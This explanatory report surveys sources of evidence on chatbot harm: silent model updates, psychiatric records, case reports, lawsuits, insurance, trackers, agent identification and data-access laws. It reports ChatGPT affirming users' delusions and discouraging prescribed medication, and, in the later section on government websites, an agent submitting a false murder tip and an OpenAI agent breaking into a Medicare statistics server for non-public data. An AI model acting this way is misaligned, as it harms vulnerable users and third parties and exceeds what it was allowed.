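Researchers also need to know which version of a chatbot someone was using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how well nine developers disclose changes to models already in use. It calls a change *silent* if it materially affects how the system behaves toward users and the developer doesn't publicly link it to a named version and date. The developer may have retrained the model, or changed the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, the filters that block harmful answers,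 or the rules that determine which model handles a request.

All nine developers give their models version labels for programmers who build on them, but the labels don't always identify a fixed product. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, much as General Motors kept the old part number for its redesigned ignition switch. DeepSeek at least announced the releases, so a careful researcher could work out which model the name referred to at any given time.

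Ordinary chatbot users get less information. Seven of the developers also run a consumer chatbot, and none discloses exactly which dated version is answering at a given time. A family name such as GPT-5 can cover several versions. Researchers with a donated chat history may therefore be unable to tell which conversations took place before a version change and which took place after.

It is also hard to connect a developer's safety tests with the product people use. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't match these names to the dated versions that programmers select. Anthropic came closest to making the connection, by naming a fixed version in its tests. But Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders confirm that the system answering them is the one it tested.

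Their scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that a company changed its model secretly. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. They cite several earlier studies that found that commercial models' behavior had changed, often without notice to users.

Outsiders can look for such changes by asking a model the same questions repeatedly, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict or could discourage this kind of testing. Developers could also make versions easier to identify. Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a researcher can later confirm that the version hasn't changed.

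Researchers can test the effect of a new version if they know when it was released. Anthropic chose METR's sample to include conversations from before and after it released a new Claude model, so that METR could compare them, as HLDI had compared cars from before and after GM made antilock brakes standard. Suppose an unannounced update quadrupled the rate of some harm for three weeks, until the developer reversed it. Researchers who knew only the annual totals would see an increase of about 17% over the previous year, and would have no reason to look at those three weeks.

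## Medical records as evidence on chatbot harm

Psychiatric records include diagnoses and treatments, which chat histories usually lack, but chatbot use appears in them only if a clinician learned of it and thought it worth recording. Researchers in Denmark and the United States have searched such records for signs of harm, and clinicians have published detailed reports on individual patients.

### The Danish study

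*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) uses records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and June 2025, 53,974 patients had contact with these services, and staff wrote 10.7 million notes. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings suggested by ChatGPT, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read these notes and looked for chatbot use that might have contributed to the patient's illness, such as a chatbot reinforcing a delusion or answering questions about suicide methods.

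The researchers judged that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

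The figure of 38 in 53,974 patients, or 0.07%, is not the rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and nobody knows how many of the patients used one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health, but notes that there are few estimates for clinical populations. If a quarter of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be about 13,500 people, and the 38 identified in the notes would be fewer than 1% of them.

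Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mention a chatbot gives 30%, which is no better, because a psychiatrist has much more reason to record that a patient thinks ChatGPT is sending him secret messages than that he asked it for a recipe.

The figure of 38 is not a minimum for the number of patients harmed, because some of them might have been just as ill without a chatbot. The study could not show what would have happened to them. Clinicians probably also missed many patients whose chatbot use made them worse. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, called the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, describes them as cases in which chatbot use caused harm, a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

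Mentions of chatbots in the notes became more frequent over time. More people were using chatbots, and Østergaard thinks growing awareness among staff also explains part of the increase. The only product name in the search was ChatGPT, so it would have missed a patient whose notes referred only to Gemini or Character.AI.

### A larger search in Tennessee

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched its records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The search covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care, with notes from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder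 and AI-related keywords in their notes. They then read the notes and discarded irrelevant matches, which left 73 patients.

In 28 of these patients, using a chatbot seemed to have made the psychosis worse. Another 17 had used chatbots without harm. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, so a delusion about AI does not prove that a patient used a chatbot.

Of the 28 patients who seemed to have got worse, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose chatbot use seemed harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that clinicians take a fuller history from new patients and look harder for a cause. Of the 28 patients, 25 had already taken psychiatric medication, so a first psychotic episode did not mean that the patient had previously been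 well. The researchers thought the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18.

Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for agreeing excessively with users. The timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to these cases, because more than half of the study period came after the release, chatbots were becoming more popular, and the notes named ChatGPT in only 15 cases.

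Neither the Danish nor the American researchers compared chatbot users with similar people who did not use chatbots, so their results can't give a relative risk.

### What psychiatrists found in the chat logs

Case reports can show more about how a chatbot affected someone, because psychiatrists can sometimes read the whole conversation. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old American medical professional who began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit. She wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him.

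The patient described by Pierre and colleagues had never been psychotic before, but she had a history of depression and took a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Three months later the delusions returned, after she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge this as evidence that the chatbot's role was coincidental, but they think it clearly helped form her delusions the first time.

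*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London man who took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed. He refused it, partly because of that advice. Shah and Morrin consider the recreational drugs a more likely cause of his illness than ChatGPT. But a chatbot can harm a patient by discouraging treatment even if it did not help cause the illness.

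A Danish case is harder to attribute to other causes. A student in his twenties, with no drug use and no personal or family history of mental illness, came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market. In the emergency department he mentioned that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked more about it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article that said no Danish cases of chatbot-related delusions were known, and he contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the chat log only after that. In it, ChatGPT had encouraged the delusions and urged him to keep his thoughts from people who did not understand him. He and his doctors agreed that ChatGPT had contributed to the illness. He had also been under considerable stress from his thesis and from serious illness in his family,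 so a manic episode might have occurred anyway.

Doctors can easily miss chatbot use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot after they confiscated her phone. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients may also admit to using a chatbot but not disclose what they told it.

Psychosis is too common for these cases to be as conclusive as the first reports on thalidomide or fen-phen. With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, many will have a first psychotic episode while using one. A delusion about a chatbot is also not distinctive enough to identify the cause, because delusions have long incorporated the technology of their time.

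Collecting more reports does not solve this problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 self-reported cases, 102 of which involved delusions. Only 32% of the 185 reported earlier mental illness, whereas nearly all of Vanderbilt's 28 patients had previously received psychiatric treatment. The difference is probably largely because Vanderbilt's patients were all receiving mental health care, while people who volunteer their stories may be those who were most surprised by what happened to them.

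### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI can look for signs of illness in users who never see a psychiatrist. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

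OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that it had to accept some false positives to detect enough real cases. Because these cases are so rare, even a low error rate matters. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's system detected 80% of them, or 320,000. If it also wrongly flagged 3 in every 10,000 other users, that would add about 240,000 people. More than two fifths of the 560,000 flagged users would then be false alarms.

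Even an accurate count of ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania would not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed. If one person in 1,000 were psychotic or manic in an average week, 800,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would be too, even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. OpenAI did not say how common these signs were among comparable people who did not use ChatGPT. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) adds that OpenAI's estimate can't separate psychosis in general from delusions associated with AI.

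The Danish percentage happens to match OpenAI's, but the two describe different things:

| Source | What it counted | Among whom | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsen and colleagues | Patients whose notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot | Psychiatric patients | 33 months | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen | Mental health patients | 40 months | 0.013% |
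| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT's weekly users | One week | 0.07% |

OpenAI's estimate includes people who were already ill and people whom ChatGPT may have helped. The clinical figures leave out anyone who never sought care and depend on what clinicians wrote down. A weekly figure also can't be scaled up to several years without knowing how many people are counted in more than one week.

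Bergson and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's percentage of users is five times as high. Its percentage of messages, 0.01%, is closer, but a share of messages can't confirm a share of patients. The Vanderbilt denominator is also too broad. It includes all mental health patients, although only those with a psychotic disorder could count as cases, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher.

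### Do ill people simply use chatbots more?

Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and a co-author of the American case report, suggests that heavy chatbot use might be a symptom of mental illness rather than a cause, as when a patient takes many showers while becoming manic. In UCSF (2026), he also says that chatbots might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or might make an illness start earlier or become more severe.

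There is some evidence that vulnerable people use chatbots more. Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. A screening questionnaire identified respondents with symptoms that might indicate a risk of psychosis. These respondents were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but among chatbot users, 22% of them used one several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest.

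This difference could make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect. In the survey, 47% of the heaviest users were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of the rest. If people at elevated risk were ten times as likely to become psychotic, the heaviest users would have about 1.6 times as many psychotic episodes per person as other users. Even if every episode occurred in the elevated-risk group, the ratio would be only about 1.8. A much larger ratio would need another explanation, though a short questionnaire surely misses some differences between people. The survey also measured symptoms and chatbot use at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

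Individual cases suggest that mental illness can lead people to use chatbots more. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already had psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

The best reply to Sarma's comparison is that a chatbot, unlike a shower, responds to what its user says. In the logs, ChatGPT affirms delusions and adds to them, and experiments show that this behavior does not depend on who chooses to use it. When researchers gave psychotic prompts to three versions of ChatGPT, all three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate responses, according to the JAMA Network. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to test how chatbots behave in similar conversations. Such experiments can show that a chatbot responds badly, but not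 how often a bad response makes someone ill.

Ill people may use chatbots more, and chatbots may also make some of them worse. On present evidence, chatbots have very probably reinforced some people's delusions. It is much less certain whether they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Sarma said this was unlikely in someone without any underlying vulnerability, but that nobody knew for sure.

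### The study that is still missing

Two studies planned or under way should provide better data. Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to donate their chat logs, which the researchers will compare with information about the patients' mental health. This may show how people's conversations change as they become ill, but because all the participants are patients, it can't show whether chatbot users become ill more often than other people. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes the second study, in which researchers will search anonymized psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots and review some records of people with psychosis. Its findings will still depend on what clinicians chose to ask and record.

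A case-control study would probably be the quickest way to get a relative risk. Clinics would ask every patient with a first psychotic episode which chatbots they had used, how often and since when. Researchers would ask the same questions of people without psychosis, matched by age, sex, area and date, as in the Kaiser study of Vioxx. The questions would have to cover the period before the first symptoms, since early illness may increase use. Asking everyone would avoid the worst problem with existing notes, which is that clinicians often don't record harmless use.

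Such a study could be useful with as few as 500 patients. Suppose that 13% of the controls had used a chatbot several times a day, about the same share as users in the American survey. If heavy use had no effect, about 65 of the 500 patients should have used one that often. If it doubled the odds of psychosis, about 115 should have. The researchers would also need to ask about sleep, drugs, earlier symptoms and family history, because these could explain part of the difference.

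Donated chat histories would be more reliable than people's memories. Timestamps would show whether heavy use began before or after someone stopped sleeping, and the text would show whether the chatbot had encouraged a delusion or challenged it. Researchers would need long histories, since *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users drifting toward delusions over days or weeks. Researchers could also compare a patient's use shortly before the illness with their use several months earlier.

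The most complete design would be a cohort study that collects histories from people before they become ill and links them, with consent, to later hospital admissions and prescriptions. It would need far more people. If 30 in 100,000 people had a first psychotic episode each year, a panel the size of Rutgers University's, with about 74,000 members, would have about 22 cases a year. If chatbots had no effect, we would expect only three of those cases to be among the heaviest users. With a million participants, we would expect 39 cases among the heaviest users, and a doubling to 78 would be easy to detect.

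A large cohort would also let researchers compare admissions before and after a chatbot changes. When a developer switches all its users to a new model on a known date, the timing does not depend on their mental health. If admissions then fell among heavy users but not among light users or non-users, it would be hard to argue that heavy use had been linked to admissions only because ill people used the chatbot more.

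People who refuse to donate their conversations while they are ill may agree after they recover, so researchers should ask them again. For people who have died, including those whose families are now suing AI companies, researchers would have to ask relatives for the chat histories.

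## Insurers, courts, billing records and website logs as sources on AI

Some of the families suing AI companies have the chat histories that researchers would like to study. Insurers, card companies, reporters and the owners of websites that AI agents visit have other records of what AI systems do. These records don't come from AI developers, but most exist for other purposes and contain only part of what a study of harm would need.

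### Chat logs in court

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents found months of ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam had, and OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been suicidal before he began using it.

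Both accounts could be accurate, since each side chose its figures from the same long log. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the judge can check them but outside researchers can't. According to the complaint, Adam was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated several times in the months before he died.

Families don't always have the full chat log. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. He had posted some of his ChatGPT conversations online, and they seemed to support his delusions about her. Her estate sued that December and said OpenAI had refused to provide the full chat history.

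A lawsuit can force a company to hand over such records, but usually only for the people involved. These lawsuits arise when somebody has died, a relative suspects the chatbot and a lawyer takes the case. The records can show in detail how a chatbot responded to someone in danger, but not how often chatbots respond that way.

A copyright case produced about six times as many conversations as the Rutgers panel donated. The New York Times and other publishers asked OpenAI for 120 million ChatGPT conversations to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. In November 2025, a judge ordered the company to provide 20 million, with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Unlike the Rutgers panel, OpenAI's customers did not choose whether to take part. If a chatbot encouraged a delusion in one conversation in 10,000, the sample would contain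 about 2,000 examples.

Nobody is likely to look for them. The publishers' lawyers and experts are allowed to use the logs only for the lawsuit, and because the logs don't include names, they could not find out what happened to a user afterward. The sample also ends in November 2024, before most of the known cases of chatbot-related delusions.

### Press investigations and incident databases

In November 2025, The New York Times reported that it had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters found more cases than either the Danish or the Vanderbilt researchers, probably because they could look anywhere and readers of earlier articles could write to them. They also interviewed OpenAI staff about an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, so they had information about ChatGPT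 versions, which medical notes lack.

The count can't be turned into a rate. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users killed themselves at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 80,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. The reporters could not know how many of those people had confided in ChatGPT.

Incident databases depend even more on what reaches the news. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. The public submits reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event. The number of entries can rise because AI is causing more harm or because journalists are writing about it more. Famous products also attract more coverage than obscure ones, much as brand-name drugs attract more reports to the FDA.

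The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor, which uses AI to summarize news stories and classify them by whether they describe actual harm. The results need checking. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* is the monitor's entry on the Danish study of psychiatric notes. Its AI-generated text describes a study of 54,000 patients and states that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and suicides. Only 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm, and the study could not establish the cause. The monitor also treats the study as a single incident, so its totals are not a consistent count of either people or events. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

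### Liability insurance

State Farm could warn NHTSA about Firestone tires because its claims handlers had noted the make of tire. Business insurers seldom record whether AI was involved in a claim. Most companies that use AI rely on ordinary policies, such as general liability insurance, which covers injuries to other people and damage to their property, and professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's work. Many of these policies don't mention AI. If an accountant's AI tool gets a client's taxes wrong, the insurer may record only an accounting error. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) confirms that insurers can't tell which of their claims AI caused.

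Insurers have responded to AI mainly by refusing to cover it. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policies for the American industry. Several large insurers have also filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. One from W. R. Berkley is an "absolute" AI exclusion, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026).

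The insurance market for AI was still unsettled in late 2026. A September report found insurers split over AI and warned that policies that do not mention it could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked theirs. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

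AI exclusions could improve insurers' records, because an American insurer that uses one to refuse a claim generally has to prove that it applies. Its staff will therefore have to ask whether AI was involved. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new wording, and some may end up in public court files. But an exclusion also gives customers a reason to hide their use of AI, since admitting it could lose them the payment. And once companies know they aren't covered, many will stop making such claims, so insurers won't learn of the incidents.

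Policies written specifically for AI avoid this problem, because the customer has to show that AI was involved in order to be paid. Several are now on sale:

| Seller | Cover | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | AI liability, up to $25 million | Launched April 2025, limit raised January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Liability for AI agents, up to $50 million | Company announced July 2025 |
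| Testudo | AI liability for mid-sized companies | Began underwriting January 2026 |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability for small businesses | Launched March 2026 |

AIUC ties its cover to an audit, so it should at least know which system it is insuring. If insurers also recorded the model version and the amount of use, they could eventually calculate claim rates for different AI systems, as HLDI does for cars. They probably have too few customers for this now. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give underwriters evidence about AI risks, said most companies had not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). She has an interest in saying so, but her claim is plausible because the products are very new.

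*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the US government to help build a larger market for AI insurance. That would give insurers more claims to learn from, but only about harms for which a business could be liable. Someone who becomes psychotic after months of talking to a chatbot is more likely to claim on their health insurance, and that claim will record the hospital stay but not the chatbot use.

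### What companies spend on AI

Payment records can show who uses AI without relying on the developer's figures or anyone's memory. Ramp, which provides credit cards to businesses, estimates the adoption of AI models from the bills of 70,000 companies. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0%, Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3% and Fable 5 for 8.0%.

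These figures give outsiders information about versions that they rarely get, but they have gaps. The ten models on the list account for only 63% of spending. The rest may include subscriptions, which let a customer use several models for one price. Spending is also a poor measure of use, because a cheap model can answer many more questions for the same money.

Monthly totals also understate the share of spending that goes to a new model once it is available. Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, and it accounted for 3.5% of the month's spending. If companies spent about the same amount every day, its share during the eight days it was available was about 14%.

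Ramp's records contain no outcomes. Researchers looking for harm would have to link a company's spending to other data, such as its customer complaints or workplace injuries. People who use a free chatbot at home would still be missing.

### Advertising companies that already receive chat text

Some advertising and analytics companies receive much more revealing records of chatbot use. They get them through trackers, small programs on many chatbot websites that send out information about visitors. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026 by creating accounts, typing the same kinds of question into each and recording what the sites sent out.

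On 21 of the sites, trackers received the title of the conversation, which the chatbot generates from the user's question. On nine, they received the user's exact words. Google and Meta received the most such data from general-purpose chatbots. Trackers often received the data because they routinely collect the titles of web pages, and on a chatbot website the page title may summarize a private conversation.

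Nineteen of the 21 sites also sent out the user's e-mail address, sometimes in scrambled form. On 15 of them, the same company received both the address and some of the conversation. Health chatbots passed on a message about anxiety and trouble sleeping, and legal ones passed on questions about immigration status. A site called AI Lawyer sent the title and the e-mail address to Meta and ByteDance in a single request.

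This is a serious harm to privacy, whatever the chatbot tells the user. People who type their symptoms into a health chatbot presumably don't expect an advertising company to receive those symptoms along with their name. Bekos and colleagues did not test mobile apps, and they accepted every cookie request, so more cautious users may have exposed less.

The trackers' records connect chat text to identifiable people, so researchers might be able to use medical records to see what happened to them next. But users have not meaningfully agreed to such research. The records are also not an independent source, because the chatbot's developer decides which trackers to install. ChatGPT and Grok both sent out conversation titles in the first tests, but had removed the trackers by the time Bekos and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment.

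### Two incidents on government websites

An AI agent can harm people who have never used it by acting on their website. The site owner then has a record of the event. In two cases in 2026, the owner did not learn that an AI agent was responsible until the agent's developer reported it.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the Philadelphia police website to send a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," and described seeing a person in the area at the time. Anthropic had been using the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

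An Anthropic AI model's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, according to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Officials did not explain why. On September 28, Anthropic discovered what had happened, and it told the police on October 7. Two days later it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which did not name the organizations affected.

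The other case was a break-in. In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It retrieved both public and non-public data.

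Emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The team did not write to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, until September 10. It sent the email to an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

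| | Philadelphia police | Medicare statistics site |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | July 18 | June 19 |
| Developer found out | September 28 | By August 12 |
| Developer told the site's owner | October 7 | September 10 |
| Time until the owner was told | 81 days | 83 days |

OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged it should have handled its response better. It told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

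Neither incident would have appeared in the other sources. Both agents were part of internal tests, so no customer had paid for them or insured against what they did. The incident databases could not have listed the false tip before October because no newspaper had reported it.

### Why website owners can't recognize an agent

A web server normally logs the time of each request, the page, the visitor's network address and the *user agent*, a line of text that names the visitor's browser or program. The police and Services Australia probably had such entries from the day of the incident. But an AI agent's entry can look like a human visitor's. *FP-Agent* (2026) explains that many agents browse with a version of Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome, and so give the same generic browser name as millions of people.

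The visitor name in a website's log can also point to the wrong company. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) placed unique strings of text on test websites to trace which visitors supplied information to chatbots. ChatGPT got the information through a program with OpenAI's initials in its name, but Claude got it through "Bravebot", which belongs to an outside search service. A site owner who searched the logs for "Claude" or "Anthropic" would have missed that visit.

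Some researchers try to recognize AI agents by their behavior. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a test website that recorded the timing of requests, technical details of the connection, mouse movements and keystrokes. Gemini and Claude had almost identical connections but used the mouse and keyboard differently. Using all this information, a program distinguished six AI agents, human visitors and ordinary web crawlers every time. After three requests, it scored just over 60% on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications.

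Results on a real website would probably be worse. Suppose one visitor in 1,000 is an agent, and the program correctly classifies 99% of agents and 99% of other visitors. Among 100,000 visitors, it would flag 99 agents and wrongly flag 999 others. Most sites also don't record mouse movements, and recording them would create another privacy problem. A program trained on public products might also not recognize an unreleased agent like the one that broke into the Medicare site.

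### Signatures for agents

Websites could recognize agents more reliably if agents identified themselves. Under a system called Web Bot Auth, which some security companies have begun to adopt, an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests. The developer keeps the key that creates signatures secret and publishes a matching key that websites can use to confirm who sent a request. An impostor can't easily forge the signature without the secret key.

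With such a signature, the Philadelphia police could have seen in July that their witness was an Anthropic program. Site owners could also count all the visits from each developer's agents and calculate what share were harmful. A company that protects many websites could combine these counts and notice patterns that no single owner would have enough data to see.

Web Bot Auth is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* points out that some agents don't identify themselves. Developers have a reason not to take part, because many websites block AI traffic. The scheme would also have missed both these incidents unless the developers had signed requests from their internal tests. They could add signatures automatically where traffic leaves their network, so that an agent could not omit them.

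A signature would be more useful if it included the model version and a number identifying the run, like the model and serial number in an implant's code. The site's owner could then ask the developer for the transcript of that run. Services Australia, for instance, could have compared the agent's transcript with its own server logs instead of relying on OpenAI's account of what the agent had read.

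## Legal rights of access to developers' usage records

Website owners, insurers and doctors can record what an AI system did to them or their patients, but they usually need the developer's records to find out which model was involved and what led up to the harm. Developers have mostly shared those records voluntarily, as Anthropic did in its 2026 pilot, or under court order. Researchers and some governments want access that doesn't depend on the developer's consent or a lawsuit. Most laws passed so far require developers to report certain incidents, and few let anyone else examine the records.

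### Proposals since 2024

In August 2024, no major AI company was publicly known to have shared chat logs with outside researchers. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, proposed three ways to change this. Users could donate their chat histories, companies could publish statistics on risky uses such as medical advice, or companies could give researchers access to the logs. With direct access, researchers would not have to rely on volunteers who differ from typical users or on what companies choose to publish, but this option carries the greatest risk to privacy. Nicholas therefore suggested that researchers analyze logs in a monitored "clean room" without seeing the raw text, or that companies run queries for them.

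In one of his examples, Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections after researchers found that chatbots gave people wrong information about voting. Nobody outside Google, including policymakers, knew how many people had been asking such questions, so nobody could judge whether the change did more good than harm.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argued that governments should collect the data themselves. They suggested what to ask for first, and what companies might object to:

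| Data | Possible use | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total use | Measure how fast AI is spreading | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Use by industry | Find critical industries that rely heavily on AI | May show competitors where to find customers |
| Use by region | Compare AI use with economic results | Same |
| Purpose of requests, such as therapy or screening job applicants | Decide which uses to regulate first | Same |
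| Time when the model was unavailable | Limit harm from outages | Competition already discourages outages |

Regulators could use these figures to calculate rates of reported harm. For example, a regulator with 50 reports of harm from AI therapy could divide them by the amount of AI therapy. Stein and colleagues had this kind of calculation in mind when they recommended linking usage data with incident data.

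Later proposals were meant to be cheaper or more independent. *OpenAI's Telemetry* (Asimov's Addendum, 2025) pointed out that AI companies already keep structured logs to run their own systems, and suggested giving regulators limited access to them through a secure connection. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) concluded from two decades of social media research that outsiders can't rely on companies for data. Their project tests chatbots with the same questions every week. In September 2025 it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion, but the rise disappeared a week later. This method can detect unannounced changes to a model, but it can't show who was using the model or what happened to them. It is also expensive, because researchers need to repeat each question 15 to 25 times to get a reliable result.

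### Duties to report and rights to look

A law that makes developers report leaves them to decide, within its definitions, which events qualify. A right to look lets somebody else choose the question. The main rules were as follows in December 2026:

| Rule | Status | Who gets the information | Who chooses what to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models | EU regulators | Developer |
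| California's frontier AI law: critical safety incidents | In force | State emergency office | Developer |
| California's companion chatbot law: referrals to crisis services | First reports due from July 2027 | State suicide prevention office | Fixed by the law |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Due to apply to ChatGPT from January 2027 | Approved researchers | Researchers, with a regulator's approval |
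| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands | Sent in October 2026 | FTC | FTC |

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, so it could cover a psychotic episode that a chatbot caused. But to report the episode, the developer would have to hear about it and accept that its product might be responsible. Hospitals have no routine way of telling OpenAI when they admit one of its users. The Act requires monitoring and incident reports for "high-risk" systems, a category that doesn't automatically include ordinary chatbots.

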